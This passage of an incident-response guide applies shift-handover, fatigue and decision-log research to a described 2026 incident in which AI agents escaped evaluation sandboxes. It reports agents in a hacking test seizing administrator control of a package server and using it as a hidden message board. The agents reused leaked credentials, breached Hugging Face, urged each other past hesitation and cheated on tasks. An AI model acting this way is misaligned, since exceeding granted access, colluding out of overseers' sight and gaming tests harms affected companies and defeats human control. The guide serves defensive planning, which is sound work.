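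The incoming operators had heard about the pump, so they had some reason to think they knew its condition. According to EHS Today's *Why Poor Shift Handover Can Lead to Serious Oil & Gas Incidents* (2019), the platform had no written handover procedure, and the lead operator decided what went into the log. In an AI control incident, a temporary fix might be a network block that someone added by hand, or an alert that someone silenced because it kept firing. Unless told otherwise, the next shift will assume the network and the alert are working normally.

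The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Operators were starting up a processing unit when a tower overfilled and flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack. The night shift had begun the start-up. Ross's *Shift Handover* summarises the findings of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The night operator who had done the work left early, so the handover was brief and did not include him. His shift's log entries were short and ambiguous, and the day shift misread them. The night shift also had not marked which steps of the start-up procedure it had completed.

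The day shift knew that a start-up was in progress but not how far it had got, and the only person who could have told them had gone home. BP did not require operators to pass on any specific information at a handover. Faulty level instruments also misled the day shift, so a better handover might not have prevented the explosion.

In December 2005, a tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London and the fuel exploded. *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013), which draws on Wilkinson's work for the official investigation, reports that the people in the control room that night shared a mistaken picture of which pipeline was filling which tank. Some earlier handovers had already passed on a wrong or incomplete picture. Supervisors usually spent about ten minutes on a handover, and the procedure did not require them to say how sure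 they were. Their log had no agreed space for the busiest of the three pipelines, and when they were short of time they passed things on by word of mouth.

A written doubt is useful only if someone can find it later. Ross describes a 1996 study in which the researcher collected a week's log pages and handover reports from one offshore platform, 3.5 kg of paper in all. They recorded temporary repairs, such as sealing compound in place of a gasket, and operators' untested suspicions about the cause of a fault. Much of this information existed in no other system.

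Promised follow-ups can be lost in a similar way. *Lost in Transition* (Beach, 2006), an emergency physician's commentary on a hospital case, describes a 41-year-old woman who arrived confused after several days of treatment for a urinary infection. When the emergency doctors changed shift, one test result was still outstanding. The outgoing doctor told the next one that the patient was already admitted and in another team's care. Four hours after she arrived, the laboratory phoned to report a dangerously low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, and a secretary took the call. It is unclear whom the secretary told, but neither the senior emergency doctor nor the admitting team heard about the result.

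Twelve hours later, a doctor on the admitting team noticed the number among the morning results and suspected a rare blood disease that is usually fatal without prompt treatment. The patient died within 48 hours of reaching hospital. When the secretary took the call, laboratory staff could reasonably assume that a doctor would be told the result, but after the handover no doctor was expecting it.

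AI developers make promises of this sort to suppliers, customers and other companies. On 17 July 2026 OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the break-in there had affected OpenAI's data. It would have helped the people who responded to OpenAI's own alert two days later to know that this conversation was open, but OpenAI does not say whether they knew.

### What researchers have found

In 2004 Emily Patterson and colleagues published a list of 21 handover strategies after observing staff at NASA's Johnson Space Center, two Canadian nuclear power plants, and dispatch centres for railways and ambulances. *Passing the Baton*, a study of security response teams by Kent, Tuptuk and Becker (2026), reproduces the list in full. Many of the strategies concern the conversation itself. The outgoing and incoming staff talk face to face, cover topics in the same order every time, and avoid interruptions. The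 incoming person also raises topics and reads back important information.

Other strategies apply before or after the handover conversation. The outgoing person writes a summary beforehand, and the incoming person reviews the history and current state of the system. The outgoing team gives its opinion of changes to the plan. Everyone can see at a glance who is responsible for what. The outgoing person may also stay to watch the successor work.

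Patterson's team described 21 handover strategies that people use where mistakes have serious consequences. They did not compare sites that use a strategy with sites that don't, so the list can't show which strategies prevent errors or whether all of them are worth the time.

In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues studied I-PASS, a handover programme for trainee doctors in children's hospitals. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who restates what they heard. The programme also included training and feedback from observers. The rate of medical errors fell after the hospitals introduced it.

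This is stronger evidence than a list of good practice because the researchers looked for harm to patients. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old handovers, so other improvements in the same period may explain part of the fall. The hospitals also adopted every change at once, so the study can't show how much the memory aid contributed without the training. And a children's ward hands over many patients with fairly well-understood illnesses, whereas an AI incident team hands over one problem that may be new to everyone. The last two letters of the memory aid probably transfer best, because they cover what might happen next and whether the receiver has understood.

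Plocher and colleagues ran a simulator experiment with ten pairs of experienced operators at a refinery in Durban, South Africa. One operator dealt with a power failure or a burst steam line, shut the unit down and handed over to the other, who had to start it again. Each pair did one trial with the refinery's usual log, which had only general headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment", and another with a log that had specific sub-headings taken from a checklist.

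| Measure | Usual log | Checklist log |
|---|---|---|
| Expected items that the outgoing operator recorded | 57% | 76% |
| Items that the incoming operator recalled just after the handover | 42% | 51% |
| Later questions that the incoming operator answered correctly | 49% | 56% |
| Average length of the handover | 4 min 40 s | 5 min 24 s |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, even at looser thresholds than usual. Every pair used the ordinary log first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Honeywell, whose logging software the operators used, leads the consortium that paid for the work. The experiment is moderately good evidence that headings make people write down more, and weak evidence that the next shift understands more as a result. Even in the better condition, the incoming operators recalled only about half the items minutes after hearing them.

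Kent and her co-authors studied the people whose work is closest to an AI company's incident response, but interviewed only six of them. Five worked for firms that sell security services and one for an internal team in the public sector. Several said information went missing at handovers. One said notes made at 9:00 could be out of date by 9:30, and another said tired analysts rush the handover to get home. After three days and nights, a newcomer had to read six handover reports to understand the week, and one participant said teams begin to ignore the older ones.

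Kent and colleagues also showed the participants two draft templates. Five of the six preferred a form with space for descriptions over a list of tick-box questions. The exception was the participant from the internal team, who said the ticketing system, the shared record of each task, already held most of the details. An AI developer's own responders would also be an internal team, so the majority's preference may not suit them. None of the participants worked in a team that passes incidents between time zones. The interviews help identify what can go wrong, but they can't show how common each problem is.

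There is also disagreement about how long a handover form should be. Kent and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis of healthcare studies in which protocols with 12 or more items passed on the most information, but their own participants wanted the longer draft cut down because it would take too long to write. A reasonable compromise is to link to technical details and write out only the reasons, doubts and decisions.

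### The claim that 40% of incidents happen in 5% of the time

An oil company found that start-up, shutdown and changeover periods take less than 5% of operations staff time but account for 40% of plant incidents, according to *Shift-Handover*, a blog post by Yokogawa, which sells logbook software. Articles about handover often repeat versions of this figure. The post does not name the oil company, and cites the 2009 National Safety Conference of the NPRA, the US refiners' trade association.

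The conference programme (NPRA, 2009) lists no talk with shift handover in its title. A speaker may still have mentioned the figure, perhaps in the talk on near-misses, but nobody can check what it counted without the company's data.

It is also unclear what "changeover" meant. Next to "start-up" and "shutdown", it could easily mean switching the plant to a different product or mode of operation. The figures with a traceable source are about the state of the plant, not shift changes. The CSB's *Safety Digest* on start-ups and shutdowns cites an estimate that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than in normal operation, and a 2010 study that found half of refining incidents occurred during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

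Later versions tied the claim more closely to handover. Wolters Kluwer (2021) applies the 5% to handover, which sounds plausible because a half-hour handover is about 4% of a 12-hour shift. *Shift Handover Logbook and Safety Critical Knowledge Transfer* (Green, 2026) replaces "changeover" with "shift change" and applies the claim to US oil and gas facilities in general.

If the original figure were correct, incidents would be nearly 13 times as frequent in those periods as at other times. But the danger of starting and stopping a plant could account for nearly all of that increase, so the figure can't be used to estimate the risk from handovers. Yokogawa and EHS Today also state, without giving a source, that half of all incidents in the process industry are related to communication errors at handover. Piper Alpha would be better evidence for a safety manager to cite when requesting a budget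 to improve handovers.

### How small losses add up

Suppose each handover preserves a given fact with probability *p*, independently of the others. The fact then survives *n* handovers with probability *p*ⁿ. Three days of eight-hour shifts have nine shifts and eight handovers, while 12-hour shifts need only five handovers. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Shift length | Handovers in three days | Fact survives if *p* = 0.9 | Fact survives if *p* = 0.95 |
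|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8 | 43% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 5 | 59% | 77% |

On these numbers, a company with eight-hour shifts would gain more by improving each handover from 90% to 95% than by moving to 12-hour shifts. Longer shifts also make people more tired, which the calculation leaves out. The 90% figure may be too high if the team relies on memory, since the refinery operators could recall so little.

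Real handovers are not independent, partly because some facts are much easier to pass on than others. "The server is off" is probably easier to pass on than "the traffic didn't quite fit our explanation." Suppose half the facts always survive and the other, fragile half survive each handover with probability 0.8. The average is still 0.9, but after eight handovers 58% of all the facts remain, more than the simple calculation gives, and only 17% of the fragile ones.

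With 12-hour shifts, the person who hands over in the evening may also take over again in the morning and restore information that the night shift dropped. Wilkinson and Lardner point out that this can also preserve mistakes. If a supervisor passes on a mistaken account and receives it back 12 hours later, nobody new has questioned it. At Buncefield, one supervisor both gave and received a handover on the busy Saturday before the explosion.

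A company can avoid relying on each shift to pass information to the next by keeping open items in one list, where each item stays until somebody closes it. One of Kent's participants proposed something like this. If there is a 90% chance that someone writes an item down, and a 90% chance that any later shift reads and understands it, the ninth shift has an 81% chance of knowing about it, and so does the tenth or twentieth. This works only if the list stays short enough to read, so somebody has to close items that no longer matter and record why.

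### The handover in order

Wilkinson and Lardner divide a shift change into preparation, conversation and checking, and the steps below follow that order. The times are suggestions for a serious AI incident with 12-hour shifts.

1. The shifts overlap by an hour. The incoming commander uses the first 20 minutes to read the open list and look at the current state of the systems before she hears anyone's explanation. She also checks that her accounts work, because one of Kent's participants described teams handing over tasks that the next analysts had no permission to do.

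2. The outgoing commander finishes a written note. His team has added to it throughout the shift, so he isn't trying to remember 12 hours of work at the end. He records what the team knows, what it suspects, what it has not explained, which fixes are temporary and who is waiting for an answer.

3. He briefs her by voice, always in the same order. Other people hold their questions, and nobody starts a new action during the briefing unless it is urgent. If the two are in different places they use a call. Some of Kent's participants relied on text because they worked from home and a 7 a.m. conversation would have woken their families, so the company may need to provide somewhere to talk.

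4. She asks questions and reads back the main points. Yokogawa's post recommends a useful extra step, in which the incoming person says what she expects to happen next and the outgoing person confirms or corrects it. She should also ask what he is least sure of and what would change his mind. Ross notes that newcomers are in a weak position to ask about things nobody has logged, and those two questions don't require her to know what is missing.

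5. Command passes explicitly, as in the Incident Command System, and the team records the time.

6. The outgoing commander stays reachable by phone for two hours. During that time she compares the note with the systems and calls him about anything that doesn't match. After two hours he turns the phone off and sleeps, and a named deputy answers questions about his shift.

An hour's overlap at each of two daily handovers means paying for 26 hours of work to cover 24, about 8% more for each role.

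The other members of the response team need to hand over as well. Wilkinson and Lardner describe nuclear facilities where both shifts stand around the control desks for a 15-minute meeting after their individual handovers. An AI company could do the same by video, so that an engineer who hears a mistake in someone else's briefing can correct it.

The note must also be kept where the agents can't read or alter it. During the July incident, agents obtained working access tokens for Hugging Face's messaging platform. If responders had kept their handover notes there, the agents might have been able to read what the responders knew about them and planned to do next.

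### A model note for 6 July 2026

Companies often focus only on the handover from one shift to the next. Wilkinson and Lardner argue that communication between shifts and managers, or between shifts and day staff, is equally critical. The loss of information documented at OpenAI occurred in this wider communication, and the company's incident leaders had not heard of the agents' message board by 5 July.

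OpenAI has published no handover note from that period. The example below is written for an imagined handover at 18:00 UTC on 6 July, after the company had rebuilt its package server and before it resumed its cyber evaluations. It uses facts from OpenAI's later report that someone at the company already knew by 18:00 that day. The suspicions, questions and instructions are invented.

| Part of the note | Entry | Status |
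|---|---|---|
| Situation now | The rebuilt package server has been in service since 01:16. Cyber evaluations have not resumed. | Confirmed |
| What happened | The old server failed late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had administrator control. | Confirmed |
| Earlier alert | On 27 June responders traced a port sweep to an ExploitGym run. Agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. | Confirmed on 27 June. Ask those responders for their reasons. |
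| Working explanation | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control. | Suspected because of the 27 June findings |
| Open question | Why were agents with separate tasks leaving messages for each other, and what did the messages contain? | UNEXPLAINED |
| Doubt | The repair closes the route that responders found. Agents that want a way out may look for another. | Untested |
| Temporary measures | New research jobs do not receive the shared login. The server blocks the known route to administrator rights and accepts fewer kinds of request. | In place. Unknown whether they would stop a persistent agent. |
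| Evidence | Responders preserved the old server's storage. | Name a person to read the messages in it. |
| Promises | JFrog has received a report of the flaw and may have questions. | Name a contact. |
| Next decision | Should cyber evaluations restart? First read the messages, ask research teams whether they have seen similar behaviour, and look for attempts to reach outside addresses since the rebuild. | OPEN |
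| Stop and call the commander if | An agent reaches an outside address, or agents start leaving messages on the new server. | In force until the commander cancels it |

Somebody had to look up earlier alerts about the same server to write the third row. Without that row, the note would leave out the open question and describe a broken server that engineers have repaired.

The note does not mention the team that saw the message board in late May, because a responder in July might not have known it existed. The instruction to ask research teams is meant to find such people. The note also omits the three failed attempts to reach outside addresses at 12:56 that day. They were in the logs by evening, but nothing published shows that anyone had seen them. The last check under "Next decision" would probably have found them.

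The "Doubt" row is partly hindsight. A tired responder might have listed ten doubts, nine of which would have turned out not to matter. Even so, a manager who read this note on 7 July would have had to decide whether to restart the evaluations while the agents' messages remained unexplained. She might still have approved the restart, but the company would have had a record of who accepted the risk and why.

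The wording of the explanation matters too. Beach advises doctors to describe a patient's symptoms and test results and to use a diagnosis only when the evidence clearly supports it. Calling a server "compromised" is a diagnosis, while describing it as having an "unauthorised account on a server that agents used to exchange messages" takes longer but leaves the next team free to reach a different conclusion.

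### When to delay a handover

Patterson's list includes delaying the transfer when the outgoing person is worried about the stability of the process. Beach similarly advises that if an interruption is unavoidable, responsibility should not pass until it is over. ABS, a ship classification society, passes on guidance from the UK safety regulator that a single crew should complete risky tasks from start to finish where possible, but adds that this is often unrealistic.

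In an AI incident, the clearest reason to delay a handover is that a stop is still being carried out. OpenAI's responders began ending the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July. If their shift had been due to end at 18:00, the commander should have kept command until someone confirmed that those runs had stopped. A new commander arriving halfway through might believe that an order had taken effect when it had only been sent. The handover should also wait if the incoming commander fails the read-back, meaning she cannot explain which agents are still running and what the team will do next.

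A delay in the handover needs a limit, because the outgoing team is getting more tired and there may never be a calm moment. An hour is a reasonable maximum unless the team is within minutes of finishing a specific step. The incoming commander should sit beside the outgoing one during the delay, so she learns while she waits. If he is too tired to think clearly, she should take over immediately and keep him nearby to answer questions.

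Other handovers can go ahead on schedule but need more time. Wilkinson and Lardner list several that are riskier: those after a long absence, from experienced to inexperienced staff, during a plant upset, in the middle of maintenance, or while a safety system is out of action. Most of these have close equivalents at an AI company. A researcher who returns after four days off should first read a summary of what changed while she was away. If the usual monitoring is switched off, the outgoing team should show the incoming team what it is using instead.

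### The value of a team that has not made up its mind

A handover can lose information, but it is also a chance to notice a mistake. People who have worked on one explanation for 12 hours tend to fit new facts into it. Beach quotes the emergency physician Pat Croskerry, "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." In Beach's case, the emergency doctors had settled on a urinary infection and set aside evidence that did not fit. The next team received the same diagnosis and used it to interpret its own findings.

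A newcomer has less invested in the current explanation, and asking a basic question is less embarrassing on arrival than after two days. Suppose that explanation is wrong, and each new team has a 20% chance of noticing if it examines the evidence for itself. Over five handovers, the chance that at least one team notices is 67%. If all five accept the same briefing, the chance is far lower, however accurately they pass it on. These numbers are also invented, and the teams would not be fully independent because they would read the same logs.

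This is why the procedure above gives the incoming commander 20 minutes with the systems before the briefing. On a larger team, one incoming member can also spend the first hour with the raw records, without reading the note, and then tell the others what she thinks happened. If she reaches the same explanation, the team can be somewhat more confident in it; otherwise, the commander should find out which fact accounts for the difference. Someone looking at the package server for the first time in July might have asked why the agents needed to talk to each other at all.

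There are good objections to having the incoming team challenge the outgoing team's explanations. A newcomer knows less, and many of her questions will already have answers. A team that reopens every question twice a day will get little else done, and the outgoing team may feel that its work is being judged. The evidence that fresh eyes help here also comes mainly from case reviews, which share the bias of accident inquiries. A sensible limit would be an hour, covering only the explanations on which the next important decision depends.

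A fresh team should also be quicker to question a measure than to undo it. If the person who knew what a network block was for is asleep, someone who has just arrived may see no point in it and remove it. The block should stay in place until the new arrival has spoken to that person or found the reason in the record.

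## Sustaining the response for weeks and deciding when to resume

OpenAI's responders began stopping the agents on 19 July 2026. On 26 August, more than five weeks later, OpenAI wrote that some research was slowly resuming and that other work still needed upgrades. Few teams are set up for an emergency that long. In the first two days, senior people clear their diaries and everyone has heard the latest theory. By the second week, the original responders are tired, some have returned to their usual jobs, and newcomers learn what happened from documents. People have stopped arguing about the explanation because it is so familiar. They still have to decide when to restart the agents, which is one of the hardest decisions in the response.

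### What lost sleep does

*Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997) compared the effects of tiredness and alcohol in the same 40 people. They stayed awake for 28 hours on one occasion and drank alcohol every half-hour on another, and had their hand-eye coordination tested throughout. Moderate tiredness impaired their coordination more than the alcohol level at which driving becomes illegal. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, draws on several such studies in its training for nurses, which equates 17 hours awake with a blood alcohol level of about 0.05%, and 24 hours with 0.10%. The US limit for driving is 0.08%.

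Someone woken at 5:03 a.m., when OpenAI's 19 July alert arrived in San Francisco, would have been awake for 17 hours by about 10 p.m. that day.

The comparison with alcohol may mislead because it was based on hand-eye coordination, which is a small part of incident response. Other researchers later repeated the comparison with eight tests on 39 transport workers and soldiers. After 17 to 19 hours awake, performance on most tests matched performance at a 0.05% blood alcohol level. On a watch-keeping test, reaction speed fell by 57% between 7 p.m. and 5 a.m., which is worrying for anyone who monitors agents overnight. But scores on a logical reasoning test fell by only 5 to 10%.

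A possible reason, according to the review *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults*, is that lack of sleep harms creative thinking more than thinking that follows rules. It also makes people fall back on habit and perceive risk less well. A tired team can therefore probably still carry out a written shutdown procedure, but it is less able to notice that its explanation is wrong or judge whether a restart is safe. If the agents have already stopped, a commander should leave those questions for rested people in the morning.

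Tired people are also poor judges of their own condition. In the driving-simulator experiment reported in *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, sleep-deprived participants said they felt less impaired after coffee, although their driving had got worse. Shifts have to end at a set time, because a committed responder will usually say she is fine.

According to *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use*, losing one to three hours of sleep in a single night can reduce alertness the next day, and the effects can accumulate over several nights. An engineer who takes a call at 3 a.m. every night for a week may be unfit to make decisions by the end of the week, even without missing a whole night's sleep.

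### How many people continuous cover takes

Covering one role around the clock for a week takes 14 shifts of 12 hours, or 168 hours of work. An hour's overlap at each handover lengthens every shift to 13 hours and raises the total to 182.

| People sharing one role | Average hours each per week | How long they could keep it up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | Two or three days |
| 3 | 61 | About a week |
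| 4 | 46 | Several weeks, if nobody falls ill |
| 5 | 36 | Months, with room for leave |

The last column is a judgement, since no study has tested these rotas on AI incidents. With two people, each works 13 hours and stays reachable for two more, which leaves nine hours to travel, eat and sleep. With five people, each away 15% of the time, those at work average about 43 hours a week. Continuous cover for more than a month therefore needs five people per role.

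Eight-hour shifts with the same overlap take 189 hours, only 4% more, so five people are still enough. Studies of industrial accidents found that accident rates roughly double after 12 hours of continuous work, which favours the shorter shifts. However, shorter shifts add a third handover every day. A team could reasonably start with 12-hour shifts, while much of its knowledge is still in people's heads, and change to eight hours once it has written that knowledge down.

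Suppose the response has five roles: commander, operations lead, planning lead, communication lead, and a specialist in the affected systems. Staffing all of them around the clock would take 25 people, more than many security teams have. If only the commander and operations lead roles are staffed around the clock, they need ten people. The other three roles can be staffed ten hours a day, seven days a week. That is 70 hours a week, so each needs two people, which brings the total down to 16.

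A company with eight suitable people can't do even that for long. It can borrow staff or hire an outside response firm, though newcomers need time to learn the systems. It can also stop more of the agents. If every run that might be involved has ended and its network access is off, the ordinary on-call responder can cover the night. Stopping fewer agents saves computing work, but people then have to watch whatever is still running, and a small team should consider that when it decides how much to shut down.

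The rota has to start on the first day. If everyone stays to help, nobody will be fit to take over at midnight. Someone who got up at 7 a.m. and begins a night shift at 7 p.m. will have been awake for 24 hours before it ends. The commander should send the night team home by noon, even though they will want to stay.

The team may depend on one person for some knowledge, such as the engineer who built the package server, and she can't be on duty around the clock. The team can save its questions for two fixed calls a day, have a colleague sit in on the calls, and wake her only for decisions that would be dangerous to make without her.

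### Mann Gulch

On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers (firefighters who arrive by parachute) landed near a small fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, where a ranger had been working alone. Less than two hours later the fire caught them, and 13 of the 16 men died.

Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, argued that the crew lost its organisation and its understanding of the fire together, and that each loss made the other worse. The foreman, Wag Dodge, had gone ahead to scout and told his deputy to lead the men towards the river. The deputy normally walked at the back, repeating orders and checking that everyone understood them. While he led, nobody did that job. Dodge rejoined the crew and saw that the fire had crossed the gulch just ahead. He turned the men uphill, told them to drop their tools, lit a fire in the grass in front of them, and ordered them to lie down in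 the ashes.

Nobody obeyed the order, which made no sense to men who had never seen it done, barely knew Dodge, and no longer had anyone to explain it. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two men who had stayed together escaped over the ridge.

Weick attributed the crew's breakup to unfamiliar roles, key jobs left empty, a task that became harder to understand, and a chain of command that people no longer believed in. A long incident response can gradually produce all of these. For example, a deputy takes command for the weekend, the planning lead goes back to her normal job, and nobody notices that planning has stopped.

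But Weick's reading is open to serious doubt. He wrote that the men clung to the belief that they would control the fire by ten the next morning, and so made sense of less and less of what they saw. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post, compares this with Weick's source, Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. In the book, smokejumpers called every fire they jumped on a "ten o'clock fire", and this crew had given up that expectation before the end. The blogger found no passage in which they ignored clues, and argues that the slope hid the fire from them when it mattered most.

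Others have put more weight on the fire and the terrain. Whiteman and Cooper (2011), in *Ecological sensemaking*, reanalysed the case and concluded that researchers had underrated the physical landscape. The fire scientist Richard Rothermel (1993), in *Mann Gulch Fire*, calculated how fast the fire and the men had moved, and described it in the subtitle as a race that couldn't be won.

These criticisms weaken Weick's claims about what the men believed and who was at fault. They don't affect the observation that the deputy had left his usual job and nobody had taken it over. Still, better organisation might not have saved the crew. The disaster also took minutes rather than weeks. It illustrates how roles and understanding can fail together, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

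The precautions take little enough effort to be worth taking anyway. Whenever a role changes hands, the commander can take two minutes to restate who is doing each job and what the team thinks is happening. When an order will sound strange, such as leaving a compromised machine switched on, she should explain the reason for it. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* also recommends that everyone be able to think through the other roles, so that someone can step in when one is empty. Weick proposed this but did not test it.

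### One decision log

A handover note describes the current situation, and the next shift replaces it, so the response also needs a single log that keeps every important decision in order. Each entry should include the time in UTC, the decision, the name of the person who made it, the reasons, what the team did not know, and when to reconsider.

An entry for the 27 June alert could have read: "We are letting the run continue. The port sweep is part of a hacking test. We do not know why agents are leaving each other messages on the package server. We will review this decision in 24 hours, or immediately if an agent gains administrator rights." The entry would have taken two minutes to write, and anyone who searched for the package server's name on 5 July would have found it.

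Nobody should edit an old entry, even a wrong one. Dubach makes this point in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* about the companies' public statements, several of which changed as they learned more. He argues that a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew, what changed and why, and that it would be a failure to change the claim silently. Inside a company, overwriting an entry can also make an earlier decision look wiser or more foolish than it was.

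Even careful accounts of an incident can disagree about dates. OpenAI's technical report gives 6 July as the date the rebuilt package server came online, while the timeline in the company's shorter account lists the rebuild under 8 July. The later date may only mean that the work had finished by then. During a response, a two-day discrepancy like this could lead responders to think agents had escaped before the repair when they had escaped after it.

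Keeping the log has to be someone's main job. If the commander writes it between calls, it will have gaps at the busiest moments.

### A list of competing explanations

The log should have a companion page listing every explanation that could still be right. The example below uses facts that people at OpenAI could have assembled on the afternoon of 19 July, but the explanations and checks are invented.

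| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider has stolen credentials for the package server | Accounts connected with the server are behaving unusually | No sign of anyone entering from outside | Do the requests come from machines that run the test? |
| Agents in one hacking test have exceeded their limits | Agents took control of the same server in June | Engineers closed the route the agents used then | Does the activity end when that run ends? |
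| Agents in many runs are cooperating and may have reached other companies | Responders found a message board in June; Hugging Face has just reported an intrusion by AI agents | No known link with Hugging Face | Are there new messages on the server? Has Hugging Face seen any of OpenAI's addresses? |

The June compromise is consistent with both one run misbehaving and many runs cooperating, so it can't help the team choose between those explanations. People often count such facts as support for the explanation they already prefer. Evidence that would be surprising if an explanation were true is more useful, so the team should first run the checks that look for it.

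Trying to track every possible explanation would stall the response. Three or four are usually enough, and the commander can act on the most dangerous plausible one while the team investigates. Each explanation stays on the written list until someone records the fact that ruled it out.

### People with no immediate tasks

A planning cell is a group of two or three people who do none of the containment work and plan for the next day and the next week. They maintain the explanations page and the rota, and ask what the agents could do if the current theory is wrong. On the first day, they begin drafting the conditions for a restart.

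The commander will be tempted to take the planners back whenever something urgent happens, and in the first hour she may be right to. After that, urgent work will always seem to need one more person. OpenAI did not find a last remaining checkpoint of one model family until 29 July, six days after staff had reported the family shut down. Searching for what others have missed is a natural job for planners, though nothing published shows whether OpenAI had a planning group.

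### Finding out that two tickets are one incident

Between late May and 19 July, different people at OpenAI dealt with a sighting of the message board, a port sweep, a server failure, a question to Hugging Face and an alert about unusual accounts. Each could reasonably have had its own ticket, and nobody reading just one ticket would have seen the whole incident.

The response should therefore name one person to look for connections between tickets. Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, since six tickets make 15 pairs and 40 make 780. That person can instead keep an index of machines, credentials, outside accounts, models and tests, and search it for the details in each new ticket. Shared details of this kind eventually connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's.

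The index should also cover closed tickets and public reports, because old records can contain incidents that nobody recognised at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

Linking incidents too eagerly also causes trouble. Agents at OpenAI had used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May, but the company found no connection with the July attack. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence of a different swarm of OpenAI agents. If a team merges every such case into one, it may apply the wrong explanation to all of them and close them all when it has solved only one. A suspected link belongs in the log as a suspicion, along with the detail the cases share.

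### Communications and records that agents cannot reach

An agent with credentials like those that agents took in July could read the responders' notes, and it might also be able to delete them or post an instruction under an engineer's name.

The responders therefore need a separate set of tools, which the company prepares in advance:

- a chat and calling service from another provider, with accounts that do not use the company's normal login
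- laptops or phones that have never connected to the research network
- a printed list of telephone numbers
- a copy of the decision log to which people can add entries but from which they cannot delete them

The company's normal login matters most, because one stolen administrator account can open every service that relies on it. Anyone who receives an order to restore access or restart a run should call the sender back on a number from the printed list.

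People dislike unfamiliar tools and soon drift back to their usual chat. A sensible rule is to move off that chat as soon as an agent has gained administrator rights anywhere, without waiting for proof that it has read anything. Logs from systems that agents could alter are unreliable, so the team should confirm important facts from a source the agents cannot reach.

### Before relying on an AI-written summary

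Responders will use AI to read records because there are too many for people to read themselves. Using AI saved Hugging Face days of work in July, but METR's reviewers often found it unreliable.

The records are a further hazard because they contain messages that agents wrote to influence other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. A model summarising the board could also mistake a message for an instruction, so that model should have read-only access and no way to send messages or change systems.

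Before a commander relies on a summary, someone should ask:

1. Which records did the model read, and which did it skip or cut short?
2. Is it the same model as the one under investigation, or a close relative? If so, a different one should do the work again.
3. Does every important claim point to a record that a person can open?
4. Has a suspicion in the records become a fact in the summary?
5. Does the summary include two or three events that the team has already confirmed by other means?

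Spot checks give less assurance than people expect. If a reviewer checks 30 random claims in a long summary and finds no mistakes, nearly 10% of the claims could still be wrong. She would have to check about 300 to be equally confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. A more practical approach is to check every claim the next decision depends on and treat the rest as a guide to where to look.

### Evidence that the access is gone

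In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in Orion, network-management software made by SolarWinds, and used it to enter US government agencies and companies. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* divides the intruders' removal into three phases. Staff first find the intruders' activity and prepare the network, then remove the intruders and rebuild devices and systems, and finally check that the removal worked.

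CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* told executives to expect the work to require several days without an internet connection. SoS-VO's *CISA*, a summary of the guidance, gives the period as three to five days. Vumetric's *CISA* (2021) quotes CISA as insisting that every step was necessary where intruders had been active, and warning that incomplete work could leave them in the network undetected for a long time. Alder reports in *The HIPAA Journal* that the checks continued for 60 days because these intruders had shown extreme patience.

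Removing only some of an intruder's access can leave the owner worse informed than before. The visible signs disappear and staff relax, but the intruder still has another way in and has learned what the defenders can see. OpenAI's early-July repair held for less than two days, and on 19 July agents reused keys that earlier agents had left behind.

OpenAI was much more thorough the second time. According to OpenAI, its staff started fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, including its database and storage. They removed the package server from the sandboxes altogether and initially blocked all outgoing connections from research workloads.

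The comparison with SolarWinds is limited because spies who lose their access may spend months trying to return, while AI agents can't do anything once their runs have ended, except through any programs they left behind. But the company will start new agents from the same or similar models, and even on cleaned machines, they may look for a way out for the same reasons.

Before a restart, someone who did not work on the repair should try the old credentials and routes, search for leftover programs and accounts, and ask affected companies whether they still see any activity. The team also needs evidence about how the models behave.

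### How much explanation is enough

A restart requires an explanation of how the agents got out, why they tried, and why nobody stopped them earlier. An engineer may find the first answer in a day, while the other two can take weeks.

OpenAI later found that most of the agents already had the answers to their tasks through cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked how they had found the answer, and no server repair would have removed that motive. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so continuing the attack gained them nothing.

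A workable standard for resuming is that the team can explain the incident well enough to predict what the agents will do after the restart, and that it writes the prediction down. Waiting for a complete explanation would be excessive, since researchers may argue about the causes for years. If the explanation covers only one type of test, only work unlike that test can resume. If the agents then do something the team did not predict, that alone is a reason to stop again.

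A senior person with no stake in the schedule must approve resuming, as in the decision-rights table. Researchers may object that delay doesn't hurt this person, so they will always refuse. To guard against this, a refusal should state what evidence is missing and the date the approver will review the request again.

### Coming back in stages

After the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from doing any work that could run code or reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each workload separately, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first. The strictest requirements applied to hacking-related work and to Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability.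 ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk hacking tests were not automatically allowed to resume.

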